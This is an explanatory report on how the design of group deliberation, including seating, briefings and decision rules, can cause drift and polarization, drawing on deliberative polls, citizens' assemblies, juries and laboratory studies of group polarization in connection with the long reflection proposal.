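# How the design of group deliberation affects drift and polarization: evidence from deliberative polls, citizens' assemblies and juries

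## The question, and the kinds of deliberation that bear on it

Group deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons about a shared question, often before a decision. Courts, governments and researchers all organise it. Besides the question itself, organisers must decide who sits with whom, who speaks first, what the briefing papers contain and whether the group votes at the end. Social scientists have studied for decades how much these choices affect a group's conclusions. Their results matter for juries, for public policy and for the long reflection, a proposal from moral philosophy that humanity spend an extended period working out its values before making irreversible decisions about its future.

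### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have done most to promote the idea. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), on threats to humanity's survival, proposes a strategy in three phases. Humanity first reduces the risk of its own destruction to a low level and keeps it there. It then reflects on which future would be best, and only then starts to build it. The blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes the passages that describe Ord's aim of reaching "a final answer" about the best kind of future for humanity. This would be the true answer if moral questions have true answers, and otherwise the one people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. Ord allows that people may never converge, in which case he would settle for the best conciliation between the remaining views. He guesses that this reflection deserves "centuries (or more)".

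MacAskill has suggested longer periods. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which he imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years and, another time, a period of a million years. He argues that humanity might last for billions of years, so 10,000 years would be like the few minutes a person might spend thinking before choosing a career. He thinks reflection is needed because even Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious, defended slavery. People today probably make moral mistakes just as deep, in his view, and a civilisation that spread to the stars without finding them would take them along.

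He also expects AI to help by supplying arguments and perhaps new moral experiences, while people keep the judgment about right and wrong or hand it over very gradually. The blog post *For A Deep Reflection* argues that AI might fit more reflection into a few years than humans could manage in a thousand. It adds that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact plan.

MacAskill now describes it as one of several possible forms of "viatopia", his word for a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. His essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, lists conditions that might help a society get there, including structuring collective deliberations "so that better arguments and ideas win out over time". The essay does not explain how to do that. In the earlier interviews he had said only that he wanted as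 little as possible locked in at the start, and that he would like others to work out the structure.

### Why the procedure could decide the result

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill said that the merit of moral arguments is one of many forces that act on what people believe, and that he thinks it is "a weak force, unfortunately". He wants the long reflection to give good moral arguments a chance to change people's minds before anyone locks in a set of values. But dealing with war, poverty and haste would not by itself remove the other forces. People would presumably still like to agree with their friends and defer to confident speakers. The essay *the long reflection as the great stagnation* lists several ways an idea can spread without being right: it may be fun to believe, it may make the believer look good, or its adherents may stigmatise everyone else.

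Suppose that organisers could run the whole reflection twice, with the same people and the same arguments, and change only the seating plan. If the two runs reached different conclusions, the outcome would have depended on the seating plan or chance, when it was supposed to depend on reasons. Matching conclusions would be reassuring, though both runs might still share a bias. Nobody can run this experiment on humanity, but researchers can run something like it many times with small groups, which is why studies of ordinary discussions are relevant to a proposal on a much larger scale.

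The stakes are higher than in ordinary politics, where a legislature can usually repeal a bad law. In 80,000 Hours' interview *#72*, Ord said that the choices that follow the reflection may well be impossible to revise. So he wanted a consensus that people in a thousand years would still be expected to accept, rather than a truce between factions that reflects their power today. He thought that current political discourse falls far short of this.

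Compromise does not avoid the problem either. Both philosophers have considered deals in which holders of different views divide up the resources of the universe. If one view had already lost most of its supporters because of how the organisers arranged the discussion, those who remained would have a weaker claim when bargaining, and the compromise would reflect the earlier distortion.

A deliberation procedure probably cannot be neutral, in the sense of having no influence at all. A commenter on the "great stagnation" essay points out that pausing to reflect changes how people reflect. Many people form their deepest commitments in response to something urgent and terrible, and fewer would do so in a world that has its emergencies under control. The commenter does not call this good or bad. Designers need a way to judge which of a procedure's effects are acceptable.

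### Drift and justified change

In this report, drift means a change in a group's position that comes from procedure or social pressure rather than from reasons its members would accept on full consideration. Drift is judged against each person's full-consideration attitude, the view they would hold with unlimited information and reflection, which nobody can observe directly.

Suppose twelve residents meet to discuss closing a street to cars. Seven favour the closure at the start and two at the end. In one version of the meeting, a resident mentions that ambulances from the nearby station have no other way out. The others had not known this, and five of them change their minds. In another version, nobody offers a new fact or argument, but the first three speakers happen to oppose the closure and speak confidently. Five people who had favoured it switch sides because they don't want to stand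 out. The tallies are the same in both versions, but only the second shift is drift, because no new fact or argument caused it.

Myers and Mendelberg (2013) argue in *Political Deliberation*, a review of research on small-group discussion, that a change of opinion alone reveals little about the discussion that produced it. Opinions can change because of manipulation by powerful people, prejudice, or talk that dwells on what the majority already knows. People may also discuss a question well, learn a good deal and find that they had been right all along, so a group whose opinions don't change has not necessarily failed.

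Real cases are less clear-cut than the street example. Procedure can help bring out reasons. If the chair had asked every resident to speak in turn, the fact about the ambulances might have come out in the second meeting too. Other people's opinions can also be evidence. If a neighbour who has studied traffic for years opposes the closure, it is sensible to reconsider even before hearing why. Someone who nods in agreement may therefore be showing reasonable deference or may just be uncomfortable disagreeing, and an observer often can't tell which. A researcher can, however, vary the procedure while holding the available reasons fixed, and see whether the outcome changes.

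### Four settings in which researchers study deliberation

Most of the relevant evidence comes from laboratory groups, juries, deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies. These settings differ most in what Myers and Mendelberg call context, the features set before discussion begins, such as the decision rule. In their view, context matters most for practical research because it is often all that designers can directly control. The table shows the usual form of each setting, though individual studies and jurisdictions vary. It lists mock juries, which researchers convene for study, separately from real ones.

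| Format | Who takes part | How long it lasts | What participants hear | Whether they must decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory group | A handful of volunteers, often students | Often an hour or less | A task and whatever facts the experimenter supplies | Depends on the experiment |
| Mock jury | Students, other volunteers or people eligible for jury service | Often an hour or two | A written summary or film of a trial | Usually, but nothing follows from the verdict |
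| Real jury | Commonly twelve citizens, fewer in some courts | Days or weeks of trial, then hours or days of discussion | Evidence, argument from both sides, the judge's instructions on the law | Yes, unanimously or by a large majority |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample, typically a few hundred people | A weekend | A balanced briefing and answers from a panel of experts | No |
| Citizens' assembly | Dozens of people, sometimes more than a hundred, chosen by lottery | Several weekends or months | Teaching by experts, often with submissions from the public | Yes, they vote on recommendations |

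**Laboratory groups** give the clearest evidence about causes. In a common design, the experimenter randomly assigns groups to different conditions and asks each person for a private answer before and after the group talks. If half of the groups must reach agreement and the other half need only talk, the two halves differ on average in nothing else, so a large enough difference in their answers must come from the rule. Other people may answer twice without any discussion, to show how much opinions change without it. The weakness is that the participants are usually strangers with little at stake, and they may never have thought about the question before. A laboratory effect therefore shows that a mechanism exists, but not how strong it is among people who know the subject or will meet again.

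Juries are at the other end of the range in their consequences. A real verdict can send someone to prison, and in American civil cases jurors may also set the damages a defendant must pay. Jurors deliberate in private, with a foreperson chosen from among them but no trained moderator. If they cannot agree, the judge may have to declare a mistrial. These features make juries a valuable test of whether people behave differently when the outcome matters, but also make them hard to study. Courts generally keep researchers out of the jury room, so scholars rely on verdict records and jurors' later accounts. Each jury also hears a different case, so a harsh verdict may simply reflect strong evidence.

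Researchers use mock juries to get around that last difficulty. They show the same trial to many groups, record each juror's view before the discussion, and change a single feature between groups, such as the sum that the plaintiff's lawyer requests. This gives them laboratory control over a realistic task, but the verdicts have no real consequences. Jury research is most convincing when a pattern with a known cause in mock trials also appears in the records of real ones.

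The political scientist James Fishkin developed the **deliberative poll** to find out what a whole public would think if it had a good chance to consider an issue. O'Flynn and Sood describe the steps in *What Would Dahl Say?* Organisers survey a random sample of the population and invite some or all of the respondents to an event, which usually lasts a weekend. Participants talk in small groups under trained moderators, who keep the discussion civil, encourage shy people to speak, restrain talkative ones and make sure the group discusses the main arguments in the briefing document. The only thing each group has to agree on is its questions for a panel of experts. The organisers then repeat the survey.

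Participants do not have to agree on a common position, so the second survey records individual opinions rather than a negotiated text. Some polls also survey a control group of similar people who did not attend, so that analysts can subtract the effect of that week's news. Organisers often assign participants to small groups at random. Some groups are then more diverse than others by chance, which lets researchers test whether diversity made a difference.

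The sample is not perfectly random, because on average about three quarters of the people invited do not attend, according to O'Flynn and Sood, who examined data from 14 polls. Attendance ranged from nearly 92 per cent of invitees at a local poll in China to about 12 per cent in Greece and 4.1 per cent in Argentina. Those who attend typically know more about politics than those who do not. Speaking time is also short. Five hours shared among a group of twenty gives each person at most fifteen minutes, and O'Flynn and Sood put the figure at ten, for several issues together. Polls are therefore good evidence of how a fairly broad public shifts after a short, well-run discussion, but they provide little evidence about the effects of longer deliberation.

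The best evidence on long deliberations comes from **citizens' assemblies**. The assembly on electoral reform in British Columbia, Canada, spent most of 2004 on one question. Its members first learned how voting systems work, then held public hearings around the province, and then debated the options and voted for a recommendation, which the government put to a referendum. Over these months, researchers can follow changes that a weekend is too short to show, such as whether early opinions harden or whether members come to depend on the staff who teach them. Members also know that a government may act on what they say.

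Assemblies are harder to compare than mock juries. There are far fewer of them, each has its own topic, staff and rules, and no government convenes a second assembly on the same question to test whether a different timetable would change the result. When members of an assembly change their minds over several months, researchers can usually tell when they did so and what they had just heard, but it is much harder to tell what they would have concluded under another design.

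## Measuring drift and polarization

Researchers disagree about whether deliberation polarizes people, partly because they do not all measure the same thing. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a list of nine definitions of polarization and a review of eighty papers, of which roughly half reported more polarization after deliberation and the rest reported less. Anyone testing whether a procedure causes drift has to decide what to measure and what conclusions the measurements can support.

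### Two surveys and a control group

Researchers usually rely on before-and-after surveys like those used in deliberative polls. Participants should answer both surveys in private and complete the first before they see any briefing.

Participants need to answer privately because people sometimes give way in public without changing their minds, and a show of hands would record this as a change of opinion. They also need to complete the first survey before reading the briefing, which can be slanted. Otherwise, the briefing's influence would already be in their "before" answers and nobody would notice.

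A control group, which answers both surveys but does not attend, helps account for more than the effect of the week's news. Answering a survey twice can itself change the answers, which is called panel conditioning. Answers also vary by chance. Someone who hesitates between 6 and 9 and happens to tick 9 will often tick a lower number next time, so extreme answers tend to move towards the middle even if nobody has reconsidered anything. If organisers assign people at random to the event or the control group, they can remove these effects by subtracting the control group's change from the participants' change. For example, if average support for a proposal rises from 0.60 to 0.70 among participants and from 0.60 to 0.64 among controls, the event added about 0.06.

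That figure reflects the effect of the whole event, including the briefing and the experts. To isolate the effect of discussion, organisers would need another group that read the same briefing and heard the same experts but didn't discuss them.

### Homogenization, polarization and domination

A team of political scientists who analysed 21 deliberative polls defined three measures of how a group's views change. They put every answer on a scale from 0 (completely against) to 1 (completely in favour), with 0.5 as neutral, and calculated each measure for each small group on each issue.

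**Homogenization** is a fall in the spread of views. The team measured spread by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a member's answer and the group's average:

H = standard deviation before − standard deviation after

H reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the group starts at 0, half starts at 1, and everyone ends at the same position. It is negative if views move further apart.

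**Polarization** here means group polarization, a move of the average towards the extreme that was nearer at the start:

P = S × (average after − average before)

S is +1 if the average started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. A group that moves from 0.6 to 0.7 scores +0.1, and so does one that moves from 0.4 to 0.3. A group that starts at exactly 0.5 leans neither way, so the measure does not apply to it.

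The team called negative values "moderation", which can mislead. A group that moves from 0.6 to 0.1 scores −0.5, although it ends much closer to an extreme than it began. P also differs from partisan polarization, the distance between the average views of opposed camps. If the two camps in a group move apart by equal amounts, the group's average does not change and P is zero.

**Domination** is a move of the whole group's average towards the view that its socially advantaged members held at the start:

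D = R × (average after − average before)

R is +1 if the advantaged members' initial average was above the group's and −1 if it was below. The team made separate calculations for three kinds of advantaged members: men, people with more education than the median participant, and people with higher incomes.

Despite its name, D can be positive even when no members overbore others. If five men start at 0.8 and five women start at 0.4, the group's average is 0.6. If the women then move to 0.5 and the men stay at 0.8, the average rises to 0.65 and D is +0.05. If the women instead stay at 0.4 and the men move to 0.9, D is again +0.05, though no woman has changed her mind. An analyst who suspects domination should therefore also look at the two subgroups separately.

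### Opinion mixing

All three measures describe the group as a whole, so very different changes among its members can produce the same scores. The example below shows five people's views before a discussion and two possible sets of their views afterwards.

| Person | Before | After, parallel case | After, reshuffled case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Carla | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
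| Dev | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Eva | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The average rises from 0.7 to 0.8 in both cases, so polarization is +0.1 in both. Both cases end with the same five numbers in a different order, so the spread is also the same, and homogenization is zero. But in the parallel case everyone moved up by one step, while in the reshuffled case Ana and Ben, the least enthusiastic at the start, became the most enthusiastic.

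Goyal and colleagues propose to measure this difference, which they call **opinion mixing**, with a statistic called Kendall's tau. It compares every possible pair of people and checks whether the one who gave the higher answer before also gave the higher answer afterwards:

tau = (pairs that kept their order − pairs that swapped) ÷ all pairs

Five people make ten pairs. In the parallel case, all ten pairs keep their order, so tau is (10 − 0) ÷ 10, or 1. In the reshuffled case, only three pairs keep their order (Ana and Ben, Carla and Dev, Carla and Eva) and the other seven swap. Tau is then (3 − 7) ÷ 10, or −0.4, and the lower value means more mixing.

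Goyal and colleagues suggest that a parallel shift may reflect conformity, while reshuffling may indicate that people have engaged with the arguments. This is a plausible rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. If all five people learn that the proposal would cost half as much as they had thought, they might all reasonably become a little more favourable, and tau would be 1. People with no settled opinion may give a different number each time they are asked, which lowers tau without any reconsideration, so tau must also be compared with a control group.

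### Two large polls with controls

Goyal and colleagues applied these ideas to two online deliberative polls held with Meta. The 2022 poll, on safety and bullying in virtual-reality spaces, covered 32 countries and included 71 opinion questions. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, covered four countries and included 44. Participants received balanced briefings and joined up to four discussions in randomly assigned rooms, typically of five to twelve people. An automated moderator limited each speaking turn to 45 seconds. The organisers randomly assigned people to the event or to a control group, which received no briefing and only completed the two surveys.

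| | 2022 participants | 2022 controls | 2023 participants | 2023 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who completed both surveys | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Median tau across questions | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |

Tau was lower among participants than among controls on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 (97 per cent) and on 41 of the 44 in 2023 (93 per cent). Many people gave identical answers on the survey's 0 to 10 scale, so the researchers broke ties by adding a tiny random number to each person's answers, using the same number in both surveys. Two people who matched each other both before and after therefore did not count as having swapped.

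The difference is very consistent but small. A tau of 0.296 means about 65 in every 100 pairs kept their order, and a tau of 0.248 means about 62 did. Most of the reshuffling also happened among people who only filled in two questionnaires.

The need for controls is even clearer with variance, the square of the standard deviation, which falls when views become more alike. It fell on nearly every question among the controls, who had not deliberated. In 2022 it fell among participants on 43 of the 71 questions, but the median fall was larger among the controls. Without controls, an analyst might have credited the discussions with that convergence. Participants in 2023 did converge more than their controls, so deliberation seems to bring views together on some issues and spread them out on others.

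Extreme views also softened only slightly more among participants than among controls. Goyal and colleagues measured how strongly people with high initial scores tended to come down and people with low ones to go up, with zero meaning no such tendency. In 2022, participants scored 0.591 and controls 0.582. Two sets of completely random answers would score about 0.71, so a high score alone doesn't show that deliberation softened views. In 2023 the gap was wider but still modest, with participants at 0.564 and controls at 0.526.

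Lower tau could also result from conformity within rooms rather than genuine reconsideration, because the researchers calculated it across all participants together. In one hypothetical room, the members start at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and the two sceptics defer to the confident enthusiast and end at 0.7 and 0.8. In another, the members start at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, and the two moderates defer to the confident sceptic and end at 0.2 and 0.3. The order of members within each room is unchanged, so tau is 1 in both. Across all six people, however, 4 of the 15 pairs have swapped order and tau is about 0.47, so deference alone has produced opinion mixing. Comparing tau within rooms with tau across the whole sample would help to show how much of the mixing comes from this kind of conformity.

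### Reasons given and opinions changed

To look for the cause of opinion changes, Goyal and colleagues studied a third event, *Shaping Our Future*, which 38 American colleges and universities helped hold in 2021. It had 617 participants in 116 groups and no control group, but the researchers could match transcripts to survey answers. They used language models to rate 6,232 statements for support of the proposal under discussion, for justification and for novelty. As a check, four graduate students rated 40 of the statements for support. All four agreed on only 15, but in 150 of 160 comparisons, the model's rating was at least as close as an individual student's to the average of the other students' ratings.

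Groups in which people voiced more support moved further towards the proposal. Support was scored as 0 for opposition, 1 for neutrality and 2 for support, and each additional point was associated with a rise of 1.60 points in average opinion on the 0 to 10 scale. Among people who had said nothing on the topic, the rise was 1.19 points. The association was stronger where statements were better justified, increasing from 1.60 to about 2.07 points with one extra point on the five-point justification scale. The novelty of statements made no detectable difference.

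The researchers take this as a sign that people selectively adopt well-reasoned arguments, but they acknowledge that the study is observational. The briefing might have persuaded people before they spoke, in which case the change in opinion led to the supportive remarks. Looking only at silent participants reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, since they had read the same briefing.

Social pressure could also explain much of the pattern. A listener surrounded by supporters hears more arguments but also has more reason to conform. The justification rating cannot show which matters more, because it measured whether a statement included examples or anecdotes, and a vivid anecdote can persuade without being a good reason. Novelty had no visible effect, which is also a concern because new information is one of the better reasons to change one's mind. To separate the effect of arguments from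 that of social pressure, an experimenter would have to vary the quality of the arguments while keeping the number of supporters the same.

### Why no score identifies drift

The standard for judging drift is the full-consideration attitude. The analysts of the 21 polls used it to define how appropriate an attitude is for the person who holds it:

appropriateness = 1 − the distance between the current attitude and the full-consideration attitude

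Someone at 0.7 who would be at 0.9 on full consideration scores 0.8. Good deliberation should raise this score and drift will often lower it, but nobody can calculate it. Political scientists have tried to estimate what people would think if they were better informed by using statistical simulations, but these model somewhat better-informed voters, which is very different from modeling unlimited reflection.

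Without that reference point, the same observed change can be good or bad. Suppose a group's average rises from 0.7 to 0.8. If its members would average 0.9 on full consideration, the discussion has moved them halfway there, but if they would average 0.6, it has doubled their distance from that view. Polarization is +0.1 in both cases. Homogenization is just as ambiguous, because people may agree more after clearing up a misunderstanding or after tiring of an argument. A group can even drift while scoring zero on every measure, if full consideration would have changed people's minds and group pressure prevented it.

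Randomly assigning people to two procedures avoids part of the difficulty, because both sets of people should, apart from chance, have the same average attitudes if they considered the issue fully. If their average attitudes clearly differ after the procedures, at least one procedure has left people short of those fully considered attitudes or moved them past, though the comparison does not show which.

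### The inference from near-zero averages

The researchers who analyzed the 21 polls thought their results could also show why participants changed their minds. They argued that social pressure pushes groups in predictable directions, because people seek approval and avoid disagreement, and less confident members are less likely to be heard. If such pressure drove most opinion change, homogenization, polarization and domination should all be clearly positive on average. The averages were close to zero, even though many people had changed their minds, so the researchers inferred that participants had mostly been weighing the merits.

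The analysts expected honest deliberation to produce no polarization on average because people arrive with views that the outside world has already distorted, and correcting those views could move them in either direction. If one-sided media and like-minded friends have made views too extreme, careful thought should moderate them. On issues that people have barely considered, ignorance and inattention may have kept their answers too close to the middle, and careful thought should then make them more extreme. The analysts saw no strong reason to think either influence was much more powerful, so they guessed that the corrections would roughly cancel out across many groups and issues.

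A large positive average is therefore a useful warning, and their results count against the claim that every discussion polarizes. But a near-zero average is much weaker evidence that participants really weighed reasons.

If five groups start at an average of 0.4 and five at 0.6, and a subtly slanted briefing pushes every participant up by 0.1, average polarization is zero. The groups that started at 0.6 score +0.1, and those that started at 0.4 score −0.1 because they moved towards the middle. Homogenization is also zero, because everyone in a group moved by the same amount. Domination averages zero too if the advantaged members started above the average in half of the groups and below it in the other half. The procedure therefore passes the test even though all the participants drifted in the same direction. A control group would reveal the shift, but not whether a slant or a good argument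 caused it.

Random drift can also cancel out across groups. If each group follows its first speaker, some will move up and others down. This would normally show up as homogenization within groups, because members converge on one person's view, but new information might spread opinions out at the same time and hide it. A useful check would be whether randomly composed groups end up further apart than chance and their starting views would predict. A large gap between groups matters for a one-off deliberation even if the shifts average out, because humanity would get only one of the possible results.

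The assumption that the outside distortions balance is also little more than a guess. On an obscure issue, where most people start near the middle because they have never thought about it, honest reflection might well produce considerable polarization. A near-zero score would then be a sign that people had not reflected enough.

*What is collective deliberation* objects more generally that normative political theories tend to confuse the defining features of deliberation with its possible effects. The analysts come close to this confusion when they suggest that a discussion with strong and frequent homogenization, polarization and domination may not be much of a deliberation. If researchers used that test, they would exclude the harmful cases by definition, and deliberation would almost certainly look harmless.

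### The Deliberative Reason Index

Another approach is to test whether people's conclusions fit their reasons. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) uses the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) for this. Before and after deliberating, participants privately rate about 20 to 40 statements about the issue, covering both facts and values, and then rank a short list of policies.

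A twelve-person citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, considered the future of a rough track through the Daintree rainforest. The statements included claims about damage to coral reefs and the value of access to remote areas. The options ranged from sealing the track with bitumen to closing it and restoring the land.

The researchers take each pair of participants and calculate two correlations, one for how similarly they rated the statements and one for how similarly they ranked the policies. Each runs from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for opposite ones. The two should match if the group has a shared understanding of how the considerations bear on the choice: people who see the issue alike should want similar policies, and people who see it differently should want different ones. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, writes out the formula, which amounts to this:

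DRI = 1 − 2 × the average gap between the two correlations, over all pairs

Suppose three jurors form three pairs. The first pair's correlations are 0.8 on the statements and 0.1 on the policies, a gap of 0.7. The second pair's are −0.4 and −0.3, and the third pair's are −0.2 and −0.1, so each has a gap of 0.1. The average gap is 0.3 and the DRI is 0.4. The first pair lowers the score because they agreed much less on the policies than on the statements. People who disagree sharply can therefore score well if their disagreements over policy are consistent with their differences in beliefs and values.

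On the Daintree jury, the DRI rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Before deliberating, the jurors agreed on many of the considerations but not on what to do. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this mismatch to misleading claims from both sides of the public campaign. The DRI rose in 16 of the 19 forums they studied. But they had usable surveys from only 387 of the 722 participants, and only one study, in Uppsala, Sweden, included a control group, whose score did not improve.

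*Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025) added three Swiss cases and so covered all 22 forums where researchers had measured the index by then. It reports a statistically significant rise in 14 forums and a statistically significant fall in one. Veri also worked on this paper, so most of the evidence for the index comes from people who helped develop it.

Niemeyer and colleagues think conformity is unlikely to raise the score. They argue that people who merely fell in line would adopt the group's preferred policy without changing their views on the considerations, so the gaps would widen. They concede that the index would rise if pressure changed both. In the extreme case where everyone copied the chair's ratings and ranking, every gap would be zero and the DRI would be 1, its maximum. They reply that the surveys are private, and that even pairs who went on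 disagreeing about both the considerations and the policies became more consistent.

But their argument fails when a group starts as the Daintree jury did, with jurors agreeing more on the considerations than on the policies. Pressure to conform on policies alone can then narrow the gap between the two correlations. For example, if two jurors' views correlate at 0.8 on considerations and 0.1 on policies, and one juror switches to the majority's favourite option to avoid an argument, the policy correlation might rise to 0.7. The gap would then shrink from 0.7 to 0.1. Niemeyer and colleagues say that this starting pattern is typical of many of their cases, so conformity is a more serious rival explanation than they allow.

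Flechtner, who applied the DRI to groups of language models, treats a rise in the index as necessary but not sufficient for successful deliberation. He also wants evidence of a good process and of initial diversity, measured by the average distance between members' answers. Otherwise, a group whose members already thought alike might appear to have integrated a wide range of perspectives.

Niemeyer and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, DRI scores are comparable only when groups answer the same questionnaire. If one forum scores 0.5 on a rainforest road and another scores 0.3 on climate policy, that does not show that the first was better run. To compare two procedures, organisers would have to use both on the same question, ideally with participants assigned at random.

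## Why like-minded groups become more extreme

A clearly positive average on the polarization measure is a warning sign. Social psychologists have found such averages many times in groups whose members already lean the same way. They discovered the effect while testing the idea that groups are more cautious than individuals.

### From the risky shift to group polarization

Before 1961, most people who thought about committees expected them to compromise and so avoid risks. James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, tested this on male graduate students of industrial management. Sunstein describes the procedure in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999). The students read twelve problems in which someone had to choose between a safe option and a risky one. In one, a person with a secure job for life could move to a new company with an uncertain future, and the students gave the lowest probability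 of the company being financially sound that would justify the move. They answered the problems alone, then agreed on unanimous answers in a group, then answered alone again, knowing they could depart from the group's decisions.

Twelve of the thirteen groups repeatedly accepted more risk than their median member had. Private answers also shifted, with 39 per cent becoming riskier, 16 per cent becoming more cautious and 45 per cent staying the same. About seven in ten of the answers that changed became riskier.

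Other researchers soon repeated the result and called it the risky shift. The name proved misleading, because groups reliably became more cautious on some problems, such as whether to marry or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. In Stoner's own data, the largest shifts came on problems where the students had favoured risk from the start, and answers that began near the middle of the scale hardly moved.

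In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern in attitudes unrelated to risk. They asked French students to rate their opinions privately, agree on a rating as a group and then rate them privately again. The students' mildly favourable view of President de Gaulle and mildly negative view of Americans both became more extreme.

Discussion tends to move a group further in the direction it already leans, and a stronger initial lean tends to produce a larger shift. "Extreme" here means only nearer to the end of the scale the researcher supplied. The effect is typical of questions that call for judgment, as *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) points out, and less typical of problems with a provable answer, such as those in mathematics. Nearly all questions about values call for judgment.

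### A one-sided pool of arguments

The psychologists Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed the first explanation, persuasive arguments theory. People lean one way because they know more or better arguments on that side. In a like-minded group, most of the arguments members can share therefore support the view they already hold.

For example, suppose there are ten equally strong arguments about a proposal, six for it and four against. Three people each know two of the arguments for it, with no overlap between them, and all three know the same argument against. Each knows one more argument for the proposal than against it, so each mildly supports it. When they share their arguments, each person hears four new ones for the proposal and none against. Each now knows six for and one against, and supports the proposal strongly.

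The three people in this example started with a margin of one argument in favour and finished with a margin of five, though nobody gave way to pressure or misjudged an argument. Someone who knew all ten arguments would have a margin of two. If a fourth person had brought the three missing arguments, the group would also have ended at two.

This kind of polarization is therefore hard to classify as either drift or justified change. Each new argument was a real reason, but the conclusion depended on who happened to be in the room. Members could protect themselves by asking what their opponents would say and by giving less weight to a run of supporting arguments from like-minded people. The polarization can also be an improvement. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) treats each person's starting belief as based on a sample of the arguments available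 in the world. If most of the good arguments are on one side, the group's pool of arguments will be one-sided for that reason, and combining the samples should bring people closer to the truth.

Real discussions also involve a lot of repetition. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members talked about an issue and how often they heard others discuss it. People who expressed their view repeatedly became more extreme, especially in groups where members took up and repeated each other's arguments. Repeating a point gives no new reason to believe it, so this part of the effect is much easier to call drift.

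### Comparison with other members

The second explanation, social comparison, assumes that people like to see themselves, and to be seen, as slightly better than average in some respect that their group values. On this account, a group can become more extreme without its members exchanging any arguments.

In a club whose members each think of themselves as fairly generous, each might privately plan to give £60 to an appeal and guess that the others will give about £50. When they announce their figures, they discover that £60 is only average. Several then go up to £70 so that they can still see themselves as generous, and the average rises. If the club had admired thrift, the same process would have pushed the average down. This is why Sunstein says that group polarization is not simple conformity, which would draw people to the average but not beyond it.

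If comparison matters, people should shift when they learn each other's positions, even if nobody gives a reason. *Deliberative Trouble?* (Sunstein, 2000) reports that Allan Teger and Dean Pruitt found such an effect in 1967, with learning others' positions alone producing a shift toward risk about half as large as the shift from discussion. Sunstein adds, however, that people who shift this way may be treating others' positions as evidence rather than trying to look good.

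Agreement can also make people more confident. Sunstein (2002) treats this as a third explanation in *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy*, citing experiments by Robert Baron and colleagues in which people became more extreme simply because they learned that others shared their views. Whether such confidence is justified depends on how the others reached their views. Agreement among five people who studied a question separately is better evidence than agreement among five who read the same newspaper.

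### Which mechanism matters more

Researchers can test the two main explanations against each other by studying groups split evenly between two opposed camps. If people compare themselves mainly with their own side, discussion should push the camps further apart. If arguments matter most, the camps should move closer together, because each hears points it had not considered. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments of this kind with 455 undergraduates. The camps moved much closer together, though the usual polarization also appeared to a smaller extent.

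The camps converged most on obscure facts, such as how far below sea level the town of Sodom lay, and least on well-known public questions such as capital punishment. This also fits persuasive arguments theory, since people have already heard most of the arguments on a familiar issue. It suggests that polarization caused by hearing new arguments should fade once everyone has heard them all. Polarization caused by social comparison has no such limit, because people can keep trying to stay ahead of a rising average.

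The test is less decisive than it looks, because it depends on whom people compare themselves with. Undergraduates at the same university may have seen everyone in the room as a peer, so social comparison could also have drawn the camps together. Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron argued in 1977 that comparison motivates the shifts and arguments mainly help them along. Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that arguments alone could adequately explain the shifts.

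In *Group Polarization* (1986), a review and meta-analysis of studies published between 1974 and 1982, Daniel Isenberg concluded that social influence and persuasive arguments both operate, usually together, and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. That is still the best short summary of the evidence on laboratory groups. But the size of an effect in an experiment depends partly on how strongly the experimenter varies its cause, so the ranking may not hold everywhere. Sunstein mentions a later experiment by Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui, on people's willingness to give up money for fairness, that supported social influence and not persuasive arguments. Fairness is a moral matter, so organisers of a reflection on values shouldn't assume that arguments will cause most of the shift.

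Researchers have also tried to reproduce the effect by putting AI agents through Moscovici and Zavalloni's procedure (*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, 2026). None of the baseline groups polarized, and the one whose initial ratings were furthest apart settled 0.58 scale points nearer the centre. Instructing the agents to agree more readily with unfamiliar arguments changed the shift by only 0.19 points. Since human groups do polarize in this procedure, the result is probably better evidence about the agents than about the theory.

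### Loyalty to the group's typical position

A third account, by John Turner and other psychologists, is based on group identity. It holds that people conform to their idea of a typical member, someone who is close to the rest of the group and clearly different from outsiders, rather than to the group's average.

Suppose a group's four members hold positions of 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a ten-point scale, for an average of 7.5. The members at 7 and 8 are, on average, equally close to the other three. If the group contrasts itself with outsiders at 4, the member at 8 represents it better, because 8 is further from 4. People who want to be good members then move towards 8, and the average rises. If the outsiders were above the group instead, the member at 7 would represent it better, and the group would move down. The group would therefore drift towards a different conclusion depending on which opponents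 it had in mind.

In 1990, Russell Spears, Martin Lee and Stephen Lee tested whether group identity affects polarization. Some participants discussed political topics, such as nuclear power and theatre subsidies, from computers in separate rooms, and others worked in one office with their desks facing each other. The experimenters told some participants that they were taking part as members of a group, first-year psychology students, and treated the rest as individuals. They also told everyone which view people like them tended to support. Polarization was strongest among people in separate rooms who thought of themselves as group members, and weakest among those in separate rooms who thought of themselves as individuals. In the shared office, emphasizing the group made no significant difference.

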